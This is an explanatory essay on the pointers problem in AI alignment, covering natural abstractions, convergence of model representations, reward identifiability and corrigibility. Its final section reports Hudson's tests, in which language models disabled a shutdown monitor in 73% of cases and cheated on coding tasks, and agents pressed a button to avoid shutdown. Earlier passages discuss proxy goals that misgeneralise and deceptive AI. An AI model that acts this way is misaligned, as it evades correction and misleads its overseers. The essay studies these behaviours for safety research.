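An AI can predict images that separate two human concepts only if its world model has something that corresponds to each of them. A model that represents scenes in entirely different terms may be unable to represent the difference between a happy person and a smiling robot. This should be rare if the *natural abstraction hypothesis* is true, because a capable AI will arrive at most everyday human concepts by itself. The pointers problem would then have an answer for those concepts.

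An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: many different kinds of agents in our world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people use, and they mostly come from information that stays relevant at a distance. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but someone picking it up needs only about six numbers for its position and orientation, and a few more for the lid.

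Wentworth had proved a theorem for part of this. In a world where things directly affect only their neighbours, information about a region still matters very far away only if it survives each step from neighbour to neighbour almost perfectly, because noise destroys the rest. He said the mathematics did not yet cover which agents would end up summarising a region this way.

Wentworth's evidence that people share such summaries comes from how babies learn words. A picture made of a million bits can take 2^1,000,000 forms, so a learner that treated every way of sorting pictures as equally plausible would need about that many labelled examples to learn "apple". Babies need one or two, so they must already have a short list of things a word might mean. People's concepts therefore come from a narrow set, but other minds could have a different one. Wentworth points out that a system can perform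 perfectly while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, with what looks like noise in between, so good performance alone does not guarantee that a system uses familiar concepts.

### When translation is guaranteed

Two models can make the same predictions with completely different latent variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when an agent can be sure that one of its concepts can be recovered from another agent's model.

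They call the agents Alice and Bob. Both predict two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The first, *mediation*, requires Λ to account for everything that connects the two parts, so that they are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

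The other condition, *redundancy*, requires that either part alone be enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is a good example. In a container of gas that has settled down, a thermometer in any corner gives the temperature of the whole container. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one corner from the motion of those in another.

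The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that

Λᴬ = g(Λᴮ) for some function g, whatever latent variable Bob uses,

if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

In the proof, any information X₁ gives about X₂ must pass through Bob's variable, because that variable accounts for every connection between them. Alice's variable can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of the information they share, and Bob's variable must determine it. For the converse, suppose Bob uses all of X₁ as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, so Alice's guarantee applies and X₁ must determine Λᴬ. The same argument with X₂ completes the redundancy condition.

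Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation to within ε₁ bits, and each part determines Alice's variable to within ε₂ bits, then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂,

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once Bob's is known.

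### Two batches of coin flips

Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Suppose Alice's concept is "this coin mostly lands heads", which she judges by the majority in the first batch. The majority in the second batch is nearly always the same. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Alice's judgment, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

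Bob might describe the coin by how far its centre of mass is from the middle and calculate the chance of heads from that, without ever thinking about majorities. The two batches are independent given his variable, so ε₁ is zero, and the theorem guarantees that his variable determines Alice's answer to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

Alice's concept is not a natural latent, though, because it fails mediation, meaning that it doesn't contain all the information the two batches share. If she knows only that the coin mostly lands heads, she should expect about 750 heads in the second batch. If she then learns that the first batch had 900, she should expect about 900 in the second. Redundancy alone was enough to translate her concept into Bob's terms.

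The bias satisfies mediation exactly, but no finite batch is enough to determine it exactly, so Alice has to round it. By a rough calculation, one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the bias rounded to the nearest tenth, but this rounded value doesn't explain about 0.9 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share. Rounding to the nearest hundredth explains nearly all the shared information but leaves about 2.3 bits of uncertainty after one batch. So even in a textbook case, a concept can be natural only to a degree that depends on how precisely the agent needs it.

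### What the theorem leaves open

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is the hardest to satisfy after an ontology change, since an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better. Suppose Bob discovers that someone swaps the coin between batches. He and Alice then disagree about how the batches are related, so the theorem no longer applies, and "the coin's bias" may have become two quantities. Wentworth and Lorell accept this limit and argue that a scientific concept will carry over to a later theory insofar as the old theory correctly predicted the relevant parts of the world. Their argument covers the temperature of de Blanc's room on ordinary days, but it doesn't cover concepts in situations where the old model was wrong, which are often the situations where a goal splinters.

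A natural latent also doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if the two parts satisfy a fixed constraint, such as always having the same temperature, and are otherwise independent. Many things people care about leave too little evidence for this. For example, nobody on Earth can check whether Wentworth's plaque left the solar system with the customer's name on it. Happiness leaves more evidence, such as a smile and a tone of voice that usually go together, but a good actor can fake both.

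The theorem also guarantees only that a function g exists, and g might be too long to write down or too slow to compute. Bob's latent variable could be a complete recording of the first batch, which determines whether the coin mostly lands heads but contains no separate entry for it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

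They do give reasons to expect the concepts to appear as variables. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from storing it. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from each part separately, so a system that must handle missing data would benefit from tracking it. These arguments are plausible, but they are predictions about how learners behave and need evidence from actual learners.

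### Measuring agreement between networks

Most of the evidence comes from comparing networks that different groups trained separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and inputs that it treats as similar get embeddings that are close together.

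To compare a vision model with a language model, they took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 pictures whose embeddings were nearest in the vision model. They then found the 10 captions nearest to that picture's caption in the language model, and counted how many of the same items appeared in both lists. The score is

s = average over items i of |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k,

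where Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) are the two lists and k is their length. Better language models tended to match vision models more closely, and among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16 out of 1, so the lists shared fewer than two of their 10 items on average. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

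They also proved that convergence happens in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity of two embeddings in such a network approaches

log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + a constant,

where P(a | b) is the chance of observing a near b. Suppose snow turns up near sledges eight times as often as it does elsewhere. If photographs and sentences each record every event faithfully, both will show the same factor of eight, so both networks will learn the same similarity. The proof requires each observation to correspond to exactly one event. Captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph.

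Two groups of critics examined the measurements in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some scores rise just because networks are larger. Embeddings with more dimensions look more alike by chance, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks get more attempts. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and finding τ, a score that shuffled data rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

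(s − τ) / (maximum score − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the embeddings, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are near each other, but not about how far apart the items are.

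Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argued that even the agreement about neighbours was coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may be any other car, because there is nothing closer. In a much larger set, the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a car of the same make. When they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that used the same kind of data kept their agreement. The score between vision and language also held steady if the lists of nearest neighbours grew in proportion to the set, which suggests that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

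*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model and found better agreement with better captions. It measured the language models' ability by their scores on a general-knowledge exam. The correlation between ability and agreement was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Ability at mathematical word problems was not significantly related to agreement.

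| Comparison | Items searched | Shared-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Vision and language, Huh and colleagues | 1,024 | up to 0.16 |
| Vision and language, Koepke and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Vision and language, Koepke and colleagues | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Vision and language with better captions, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | above 0.3 |
| Two models of the same kind of data, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | about 0.5 |

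Some of the dispute is about methods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the studies use tests of different strength. Two models can give every item the same neighbours but different distances. They also traced at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues reported to the fixed length of the lists, which makes the test stricter as the set grows. And they found that the correction for choosing the best layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, while corrected scores at fixed layers kept the original direction. It is therefore still an open question whether models are converging in their overall arrangement.

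*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) identifies another problem with the scores. Language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, so a low score may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than disagreement about the scene. Correcting for this changed which models ranked highest.

Because all these scores average over many items, they can miss disagreements that matter for an AI's goals. Two models could agree closely about cars, dogs and beaches but disagree about which scenes show someone giving consent, and the average would hardly change. The scores also compare how networks represent pictures and sentences, while an agent needs a model of what its actions will do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for such models.

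### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

A more direct test is to try translating between models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that turn text into embeddings. Given embeddings that two models produced from different texts, its method learns to convert both sets into a common form and back out again, without matched examples or access to the models.

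The converted embeddings were very similar to the ones the other model would have produced, even when the two models had different designs and training data. They also kept enough meaning that someone who stole a database of embeddings could use the method to classify the underlying documents and infer sensitive facts about them.

This is the best evidence in this group that translation can work in practice, because the method had to find the correspondence as well as measure it. It also succeeded at something close to de Blanc's original task, matching two models by their structure. But the result only shows that two models trained on human-written text organise language in similar ways. Translation would be harder for an AI that learned mainly from its own sensors and experiments. It can also get particular concepts wrong even when average similarity is high.

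### What the networks have in common

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports overwhelming evidence that representations converge, but no consensus about what they converge to. They might be converging on the structure of the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. They might also be similar because the models have similar designs and learn from photographs, text and code that people chose to make. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to build systems that think like people, which could produce agreement even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

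*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the possibility that part of the measured agreement is spurious correlation. It argues that researchers need to study how a system uses a representation in its tasks before they can say what the representation is about. The calibrated scores make it unlikely that shared neighbours are pure coincidence, but two networks could still rely on the same misleading feature. For example, a vision model and a language model might both group hospital scenes by white coats without either having a concept of illness.

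There is also a philosophical argument against a single set of natural concepts. Physics uses different theories at different scales, and these don't always fit together smoothly. A fluid with viscosity can behave quite differently from an ideal fluid with none, however small the viscosity gets. Even the standard derivation of thermodynamics from the motion of particles requires someone to decide which arrangements of particles count as the same. An observer that worked at another scale, or with other instruments, might make different choices and find different concepts useful. On this view, more data from human instruments would make AIs agree more closely about the world as people measure it, but wouldn't show that every intelligence would see it that way.

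Wentworth can reply that some summaries don't depend on the observer. In a gas, for example, collisions between molecules quickly erase nearly all information except a few quantities such as energy. This is convincing for a gas in a sealed container, but a natural latent is always relative to a choice of parts, and Wentworth accepts that different choices can give different abstractions. In the AXRP interview, Filan describes a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the heart rates of the people inside. Observers on different sides of the house would find different things worth knowing about it.

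If the agreement comes mainly from human data, an AI that learns from human records will probably pick up human concepts whether or not nature favours them. But this would be a weaker guarantee than agreement that came from nature, because the AI might replace those concepts as it learned more from sources that people had not shaped.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

Wentworth thinks much depends on the hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he suggests his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky is that Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to think in fundamentally alien terms. If human concepts had no reliable translation into those terms, an AI could not faithfully represent an instruction, let alone human values. It might try to keep humans around but apply its own concept of "human", and replace people with something that fits that concept and needs fewer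 resources. Wentworth gives this view about 10–20% weight, and says a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if it were right.

A reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, makes a narrower claim. He would not be surprised if an AI had a recognisable concept of an electron. He expects more disagreement about concepts that concern possible actions, and the most about *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. In his example, an AI that doesn't experience effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them, rather than by whether they are "easy to understand". He considers human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

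If he is right, the measurements of pictures and captions provide little evidence about the concepts that matter most for alignment. Natural latents also offer limited help, because the theorem covers concepts that can be recovered from separate parts of the world, and the boundary of a reflective concept lies partly inside a mind.

One commenter answered that human minds are also part of the world. An AI that predicts what people do has to model their minds, and the most efficient way is probably to treat people as pursuing goals, which would require variables for those goals. Another commenter argued that a person could learn what an alien species values, and even what it finds easy to understand, without sharing any of its feelings. These replies make it likely that a capable AI could predict human judgements. It is less clear that it would do so with a compact concept that stays accurate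 in situations no human has judged.

A third reply was that an AI whose concepts had no translation into human ones couldn't use human science, because it wouldn't understand the books. It would have to rediscover physics by experiment, which takes time. This is a good argument that translation wouldn't fail completely, but Yudkowsky had already allowed that concepts like "electron" might match human ones.

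### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

A thought experiment from the same debate shows how an AI could predict human approval perfectly without having the concept of approval. Suppose an AI models everything as quantum fields, and its trainers reward it for predicting a wise philosopher's verdicts on plans. The AI could get every answer right by predicting the sound waves in the part of the room where the philosopher sits. That region is easy to specify in terms of quantum fields, but "what the philosopher would approve of" would take an enormously long description.

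The two stop matching when the philosopher goes home. The AI can still predict the sound waves in the region, but they now come from the ventilation. If the AI's goal is to find plans that the philosopher would approve of, it may end up looking for plans that make the ventilation hum in a certain way.

Engineers normally catch such mistakes by testing a system on examples they kept out of training. That would not work here if the philosopher was also present for all those examples. The engineers also could not collect examples in which the philosopher was absent, because the correct answer in those cases is what the philosopher would have said if present.

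One response is that a language model is trained extensively to turn whatever it represents into English. Training should therefore favour a world model from which English is easy to produce, and the simplest such model may resemble an English speaker's. Another response is that no physical computer could predict a philosopher from quantum fields. This is true, but the original objection requires only an ontology in which some proxy for approval is simpler than approval itself.

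A stronger response is that the thought experiment combines two separate problems, alien concepts and goal misgeneralisation. An AI with ordinary human concepts could also learn to track a place instead of a person, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of getting the coin. And an AI that thinks in quantum fields could, in principle, learn the intended concept. So learning the stand-in is a case of goal misgeneralisation, which does not require alien concepts.

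However, they would make it more likely. As with "grue", simplicity depends on the language. To a person, "the philosopher's opinion" is simpler than a list of coordinates and air pressures, but in the language of quantum fields the list may be simpler. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would not prevent this. A complete description of the fields determines the temperature of the room, and probably the philosopher's opinions, but training may still settle on the sound waves instead.

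Even a perfect translation would not show that an AI's goal uses the translated concept. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current AIs must understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, and that this makes those concepts more likely to shape what the AIs want. But an AI that deceives people skilfully also needs an accurate concept of honesty, so finding that concept in an AI would not show whether it is honest.

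## Whether these methods need the right goal in advance

Somebody still has to decide which human concepts an AI's goal should use, even if the AI has a full set of them. Methods for carrying a goal into a new world model leave the hardest part of alignment undone if they work only for people who already know the right goal. If they don't require that knowledge, researchers can develop them first and leave the choice of goal to others.

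Much of the disagreement is about what "knowing the goal" involves. Wentworth and Armstrong mainly deny that an AI needs a theory of what is good, while the results on the other side mostly concern evidence about what someone meant. A solicitor carrying out a will, for example, needs its text but doesn't have to approve of it or have a theory of who deserves to inherit. But if the will leaves "the house" to a niece and the owner later turned the house into two flats, the solicitor has to find out what the owner meant, and the text won't help.

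### What the methods can do without

Wentworth hopes readers of *The Pointers Problem* will conclude that pointers, rather than values, are the conceptually difficult part. The agent in his model has a complete utility function from the start, but the difficulties still arise because the function's inputs are latent variables that an AI's model may lack. In the comments, he adds that people don't yet understand what kind of thing "wanting" is, let alone what they want.

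De Blanc's translation between models is even more clearly independent of the goal. His program calculates the map φ from the two models alone and uses the utilities only afterwards, so it would produce the same φ whether the owner wanted parcels at the left end or the right.

Armstrong's reason is more practical. He thinks people can extend their partial moral rules a step at a time without a complete theory, and that some jobs need very little extension. For example, a sorting robot needs no theory of what makes something a rube if workers remove every odd object before the robot sees it, and if they miss a few, it needs only a way to handle those.

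But de Blanc's φ failed for the parcel robot precisely because it ignored the goal, and each of Armstrong's steps has to be "reasonable" by some standard. The example of rubes and bleggs shows roughly how much information about the goal is missing. Training fixed the reward for two of the 16 possible kinds of object. If each of the other 14 kinds can earn either 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to complete the reward. If a preference for natural refactorings cuts these to four, one for each feature, a person can choose among them with two yes-or-no answers. Choosing among all 16,384 would take 14 bits, so the preference supplies the other 12. In CoinRun, the person's single bit was enough for the same reason.

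Those 12 bits are information about human goals, because people sort things by colour more often than by "red if furry, otherwise cubical". But they aren't specific to one factory, so a designer could build such a preference into an AI once and use it for many goals. This is probably the best argument for treating these methods as separate work.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

An AI might get the missing information by watching people and favouring simple explanations of what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't work without further assumptions.

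They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns the reward into a policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

π = p(R).

The planner p contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so more observation would add nothing. The AI's task is to split π into p and a reward function R. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

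Suppose a man drives to work by the coast road every day, although the motorway is quicker. All these explanations predict exactly what he does:

| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| To see the coast | Well |
| To arrive early | Badly, because he misjudges the motorway |
| To avoid the coast | By choosing what he likes least |
| Nothing | He takes the coast road whatever he wants |
| A point for each thing he in fact does | By taking the most points available at each moment |

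Preferring simpler explanations tends to favour the silly ones rather than removing them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running p on R gives π, the man's behaviour, so no pair that explains his behaviour can be much simpler than π. The last two explanations in the table add only a few lines to π, so they are close to the minimum complexity.

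A sensible explanation has to include more, such as the exact strength of each of the man's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, based on such examples and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

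Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. A man who wants to see the coast and plans well behaves the same as one who wants to avoid it and always picks the worst plan for doing so. The programs that describe these two men are nearly the same length. If an AI wrongly concluded that the first man wanted to avoid the coast, it would keep him away from it.

The parcel robot could face this problem as soon as it has its better floor plan. Suppose the records show that the owner personally left one parcel in 20 in the cupboard. If those were lapses, the cupboard is the wrong place for a parcel, but if the owner doesn't mind where parcels go, it is fine. Another thousand records would help the robot estimate the rate more accurately, but wouldn't help it work out which explanation is right.

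People constantly make such judgements about each other, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs don't come from observation alone. They hope that a small set of these *normative assumptions* will be enough for an AI to infer the rest.

Language models seem to make that hope more realistic, because they learn from text in which people explain their choices and admit mistakes. But what people say is part of their policy, so the theorem covers it too. Treating "that was a mistake" as sincere is a normative assumption. It is a good one, and a model may well learn it from how people respond to each other. The theorem therefore rules out starting with no assumptions, but it doesn't show that the starting assumptions have to be large or specific to one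 goal.

### Rewards that come apart in a new environment

The difficulty remains even if the AI knows exactly how a person plans. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) assumes the AI has this knowledge and unlimited data, and calculates which reward functions it still could not tell apart.

One source of ambiguity is that an action can have several possible results. Let τ(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ lead to the same long-run values, and so to the same choices, if

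Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · R₂(s, a, s′), summed over every next state s′,

for every state and action. Only the average matters, so the rewards for the separate results can vary as long as they balance.

Suppose the parcel robot drops parcels down a chute that sends half of them to the bay and half to the cupboard. The robot learns its reward from an expert who uses the same chute. Then someone repairs the chute so that 90% of parcels reach the bay.

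| Reward for the bay | Reward for the cupboard | Average before the repair | Average after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 101 | −100 | 0.5 | 80.9 |
| −100 | 101 | 0.5 | −79.9 |

Before the repair, the expert would have made the same choices under all four rewards. Afterwards, the rewards differ on whether the chute is worth using. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for every action whose effects have changed, the learned reward can have any average value and still fit the old data. The theorem covers any data that depends on the reward only through these long-run values, including the behaviour of several standard kinds of planner.

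The proof needs a reward that depends on where an action leads, and other kinds of data are much more informative. The owner could simply compare a parcel in the bay with one in the cupboard. In a standard model of such comparisons, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

exp(β · G₁) / (exp(β · G₁) + exp(β · G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards and β measures how consistent the person is. If β is 1 and the owner chooses the bay 73% of the time, the bay is worth 1 more than the cupboard. Oddly, an owner who always chose the better option would reveal less, because how often someone wavers shows how much they care.

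Enough comparisons of this kind between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for every step that was possible in the old environment. They leave the reward completely undetermined for steps that couldn't happen there, such as "heart stopped on Monday, walking on Tuesday" for an AI trained before heart surgery existed. An ontology change is harder still, because the theorems only cover cases where the probabilities change and the list of states stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines a further case, in which the learner has a wrong model of how people plan.

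Skalse and colleagues also found that most of this ambiguity is harmless if the AI stays in the environment it learned about, and that combining different kinds of data can reduce it. The robot didn't need to know about the bay in advance, but it did need to notice that the repair made the question important, and to have an owner who could answer it. Methods for detecting splintering could alert the robot to the question, but the answer has to come from another source.

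### Standards for revising standards

Those answers could come from Demski's proposal that an AI should revise concepts in ways people endorse on reflection. But people also use concepts to state their standards for revision, and those concepts can splinter too.

In his example, a society tries to please the ghosts of its ancestors. Suppose it settles hard questions by asking a medium what the ancestors would want. When people learn that there are no ghosts, they lose at once what their values referred to and their procedure for repairing those values. They would need a standard for choosing a new procedure, and perhaps another for choosing that standard.

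*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* addresses this regress. When nobody can specify a goal perfectly, the usual response is to make the AI uncertain about the goal and let it learn. But someone then has to specify how it should learn, and a mistake there can do as much damage as a mistake in the goal. Demski proposes allowing learning at every level, so that every rule can be corrected.

People can give feedback at a limited number of levels, so lessons have to carry over from one level to another. For example, the owner might tell the parcel robot that it was wrong to pick the reading of "right end" that made its work easiest. If the robot later finds two readings of "the owner approves", one requiring a written order and the other only a nod, the same lesson applies, even though nobody gave it feedback about approval.

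Demski also wants people to be able to judge the whole chain of thought behind a decision. The easy way to do this is to add a component that supervises the others, but nothing would supervise that component. The alternative is a system whose hypotheses evaluate one another and themselves. In a reply to a commenter, he says it is quite unclear how such a system should update. New evidence that changed the credibility of one hypothesis would also change the credibility of others it had rated well or badly, which seems to violate the ordinary rules of probability.

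The regress stops at any standard that still applies after the change. The society could judge its customs by whether they are consistent or whether they hurt people, because neither standard depends on ghosts. But consistency permits too many answers, and "hurts people" could splinter later. Sharing lessons between levels also has a drawback, because mistaken lessons spread too.

Demski concedes that "We can't avoid all assumptions". Wentworth, replying to him under *The Pointers Problem*, expects that a method for finding referents, with some additions, would probably lead an AI to converge on the right values if its starting model was decent. This seems the most one can ask, since the AI wouldn't need a complete goal in advance. But its starting model would have to be good enough that each correction is an improvement, and nobody has a test for that.

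### "Necessary and almost sufficient"

When introducing Aligned AI, Armstrong calls solving extrapolation for human values "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". This is a stronger claim than saying that researchers can work on extrapolation separately.

Armstrong's argument for necessity concerns powerful AIs with modest tasks. In an example he takes from Yudkowsky, an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the level of their cells, without killing everyone as a side effect. Armstrong argues that we can't build an AI that does this safely and teach it human values afterwards, because any such AI affects the world, and effects are "large" or "dangerous" by human standards. Suppose the AI finds that its work has moved enough matter to alter the planets' orbits in a billion years. By mass, killing every human is trivial in comparison. An AI that treats the deaths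 as the less important effect has failed, although no law of physics makes them the more important one.

One critic agreed that a safe AI needs some knowledge of human values, but pointed out that even early language models had plenty. The critic suggested that the AI could handle the rest like a good personal assistant, who tells the client about a difficult choice and asks what to do. Another commenter doubted that asking would be enough when an argument is designed to manipulate the client, or when the client wants help making their present values permanent.

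The critic's point weakens the claim that extrapolation is necessary but doesn't refute it. An assistant still has to recognise which choices are worth raising, and in a new kind of situation this takes some extrapolation, though much less than working out the answer would. Extrapolation is hardly necessary for systems that never leave familiar conditions, such as the robot in the example where workers remove the odd objects.

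Armstrong argues that skill at extrapolation is "almost sufficient" because it would be enough when combined with some basic information about human values. That information is a starting goal, and his result with Mindermann shows that it can't be derived from human behaviour and simplicity alone. An AI could also start with a cruel goal and extend it with perfect fidelity. On this account, extrapolation means designers need less of the right goal at the start, but they still need some of it.

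### Preferences that nobody has expressed and preferences that nobody has

How much an AI can learn by asking people about their preferences depends on whether those preferences are defined. Armstrong distinguishes real preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally undefined. He holds that more feedback resolves uncertainty about the first kind, but that an AI has to resolve the ambiguity in the second kind some other way.

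The vaccine owner from de Blanc's room never said whether the room should stay at 21 degrees or feel comfortable, but they already had a preference. They would choose 21 degrees today or next week, however the question was worded, so each answer is evidence of that preference. The owner of the parcels may instead never have had a view about the cupboard. If they approve of it when the question mentions convenience and reject it when the question mentions damp, their answers depend on how the question is worded.

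People's judgments often depend on how they are questioned and which arguments they hear. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

More data doesn't help in such cases. Suppose 80% of people accept an extension of "consent" when a survey puts one question first, and 40% when it puts another first. With a million replies, the AI would know both percentages very accurately, but if it averaged all the replies, the result would depend on how many surveys used each order. It would be 60% if half the surveys used each order, and 70% if three-quarters used the first.

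The critic of Armstrong's argument suggested that the AI could ask people how they would like it to ask and, if that didn't help, choose at random or take an average. These are reasonable ways to make a decision, and people might accept them as fair, but they don't reveal a preference that already existed. The parcel owner can also decide that the cupboard is out of bounds, which gives the robot a definite goal. But the owner has then chosen part of the alignment target, which is a different task from finding what it refers to.

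The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because inconsistent answers might come from someone with no preference or from someone who has one but misunderstood a question. Asking the question in several ways is a useful test, but an owner could give the same answer every time because of a bias they would reject if they noticed it.

### A goal that accepts correction

Another possibility is to give the AI a corrigible goal, which may well be wrong but which the AI lets people change. This is difficult because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist changes, since it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer pursues.

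Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows how to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The method begins by letting the agent refuse an update at no cost, so it never has to spend effort on preventing one. It then rewards each action as though the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

reward for action a = Q(a, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates.

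Q is the total future reward that the agent would expect under its original goal. The agent receives its new reward as soon as it chooses an action, and looks no further ahead.

Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a target. The direct path crosses a tile that has a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. A detour to a button that disables the signal costs 1. With δ = 0.5, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
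|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
| Press the button and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed robot goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. It has no reason to seek a shutdown, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not anyone sends a signal. Hudson proves that a transformed goal performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. The proof excludes goals that include their own preservation, and assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has.

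In a similar test with 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted shutdown 89% of the time, close to the 90% rate at which the tile sent signals. Ordinary agents accepted shutdown 6% of the time. Agents that couldn't refuse usually learned to press the button.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. When the instructions included the transformed version of the goal, the rate fell to 1%. The comparison did not include a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, so it's unclear how much the transformation contributed.

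The models still cheated in 92% of cases with the transformed goal, as the theory predicts, because the method changes how an agent treats correction and leaves the rest of its goal unchanged. The method therefore greatly reduces the need to have the right goal in advance. Somebody still has to recognise a wrong goal, however, and Hudson warns that an agent may do serious damage before anyone requests a change.

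None of these tests changed the agent's world model. If an ontology change left the original goal undefined, Q would be undefined too, and so would the reward for accepting a correction. Designers could perhaps avoid this by giving the bonus separately.

A harder problem is that the agent has to know what counts as a correction. Hudson assumes a set of *designated channels* and a function that determines, for each state of the world, whether someone has just sent an update through one of them. Like a utility function, this function uses the terms of a world model. Suppose the designated channel is "a message from the owner", and during training every such message came from one person at one terminal. Later the owner sells the company, a deputy borrows the password, and the AI becomes persuasive enough to influence what the owner types. The AI could then refactor "a message from the owner"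 in several natural ways.

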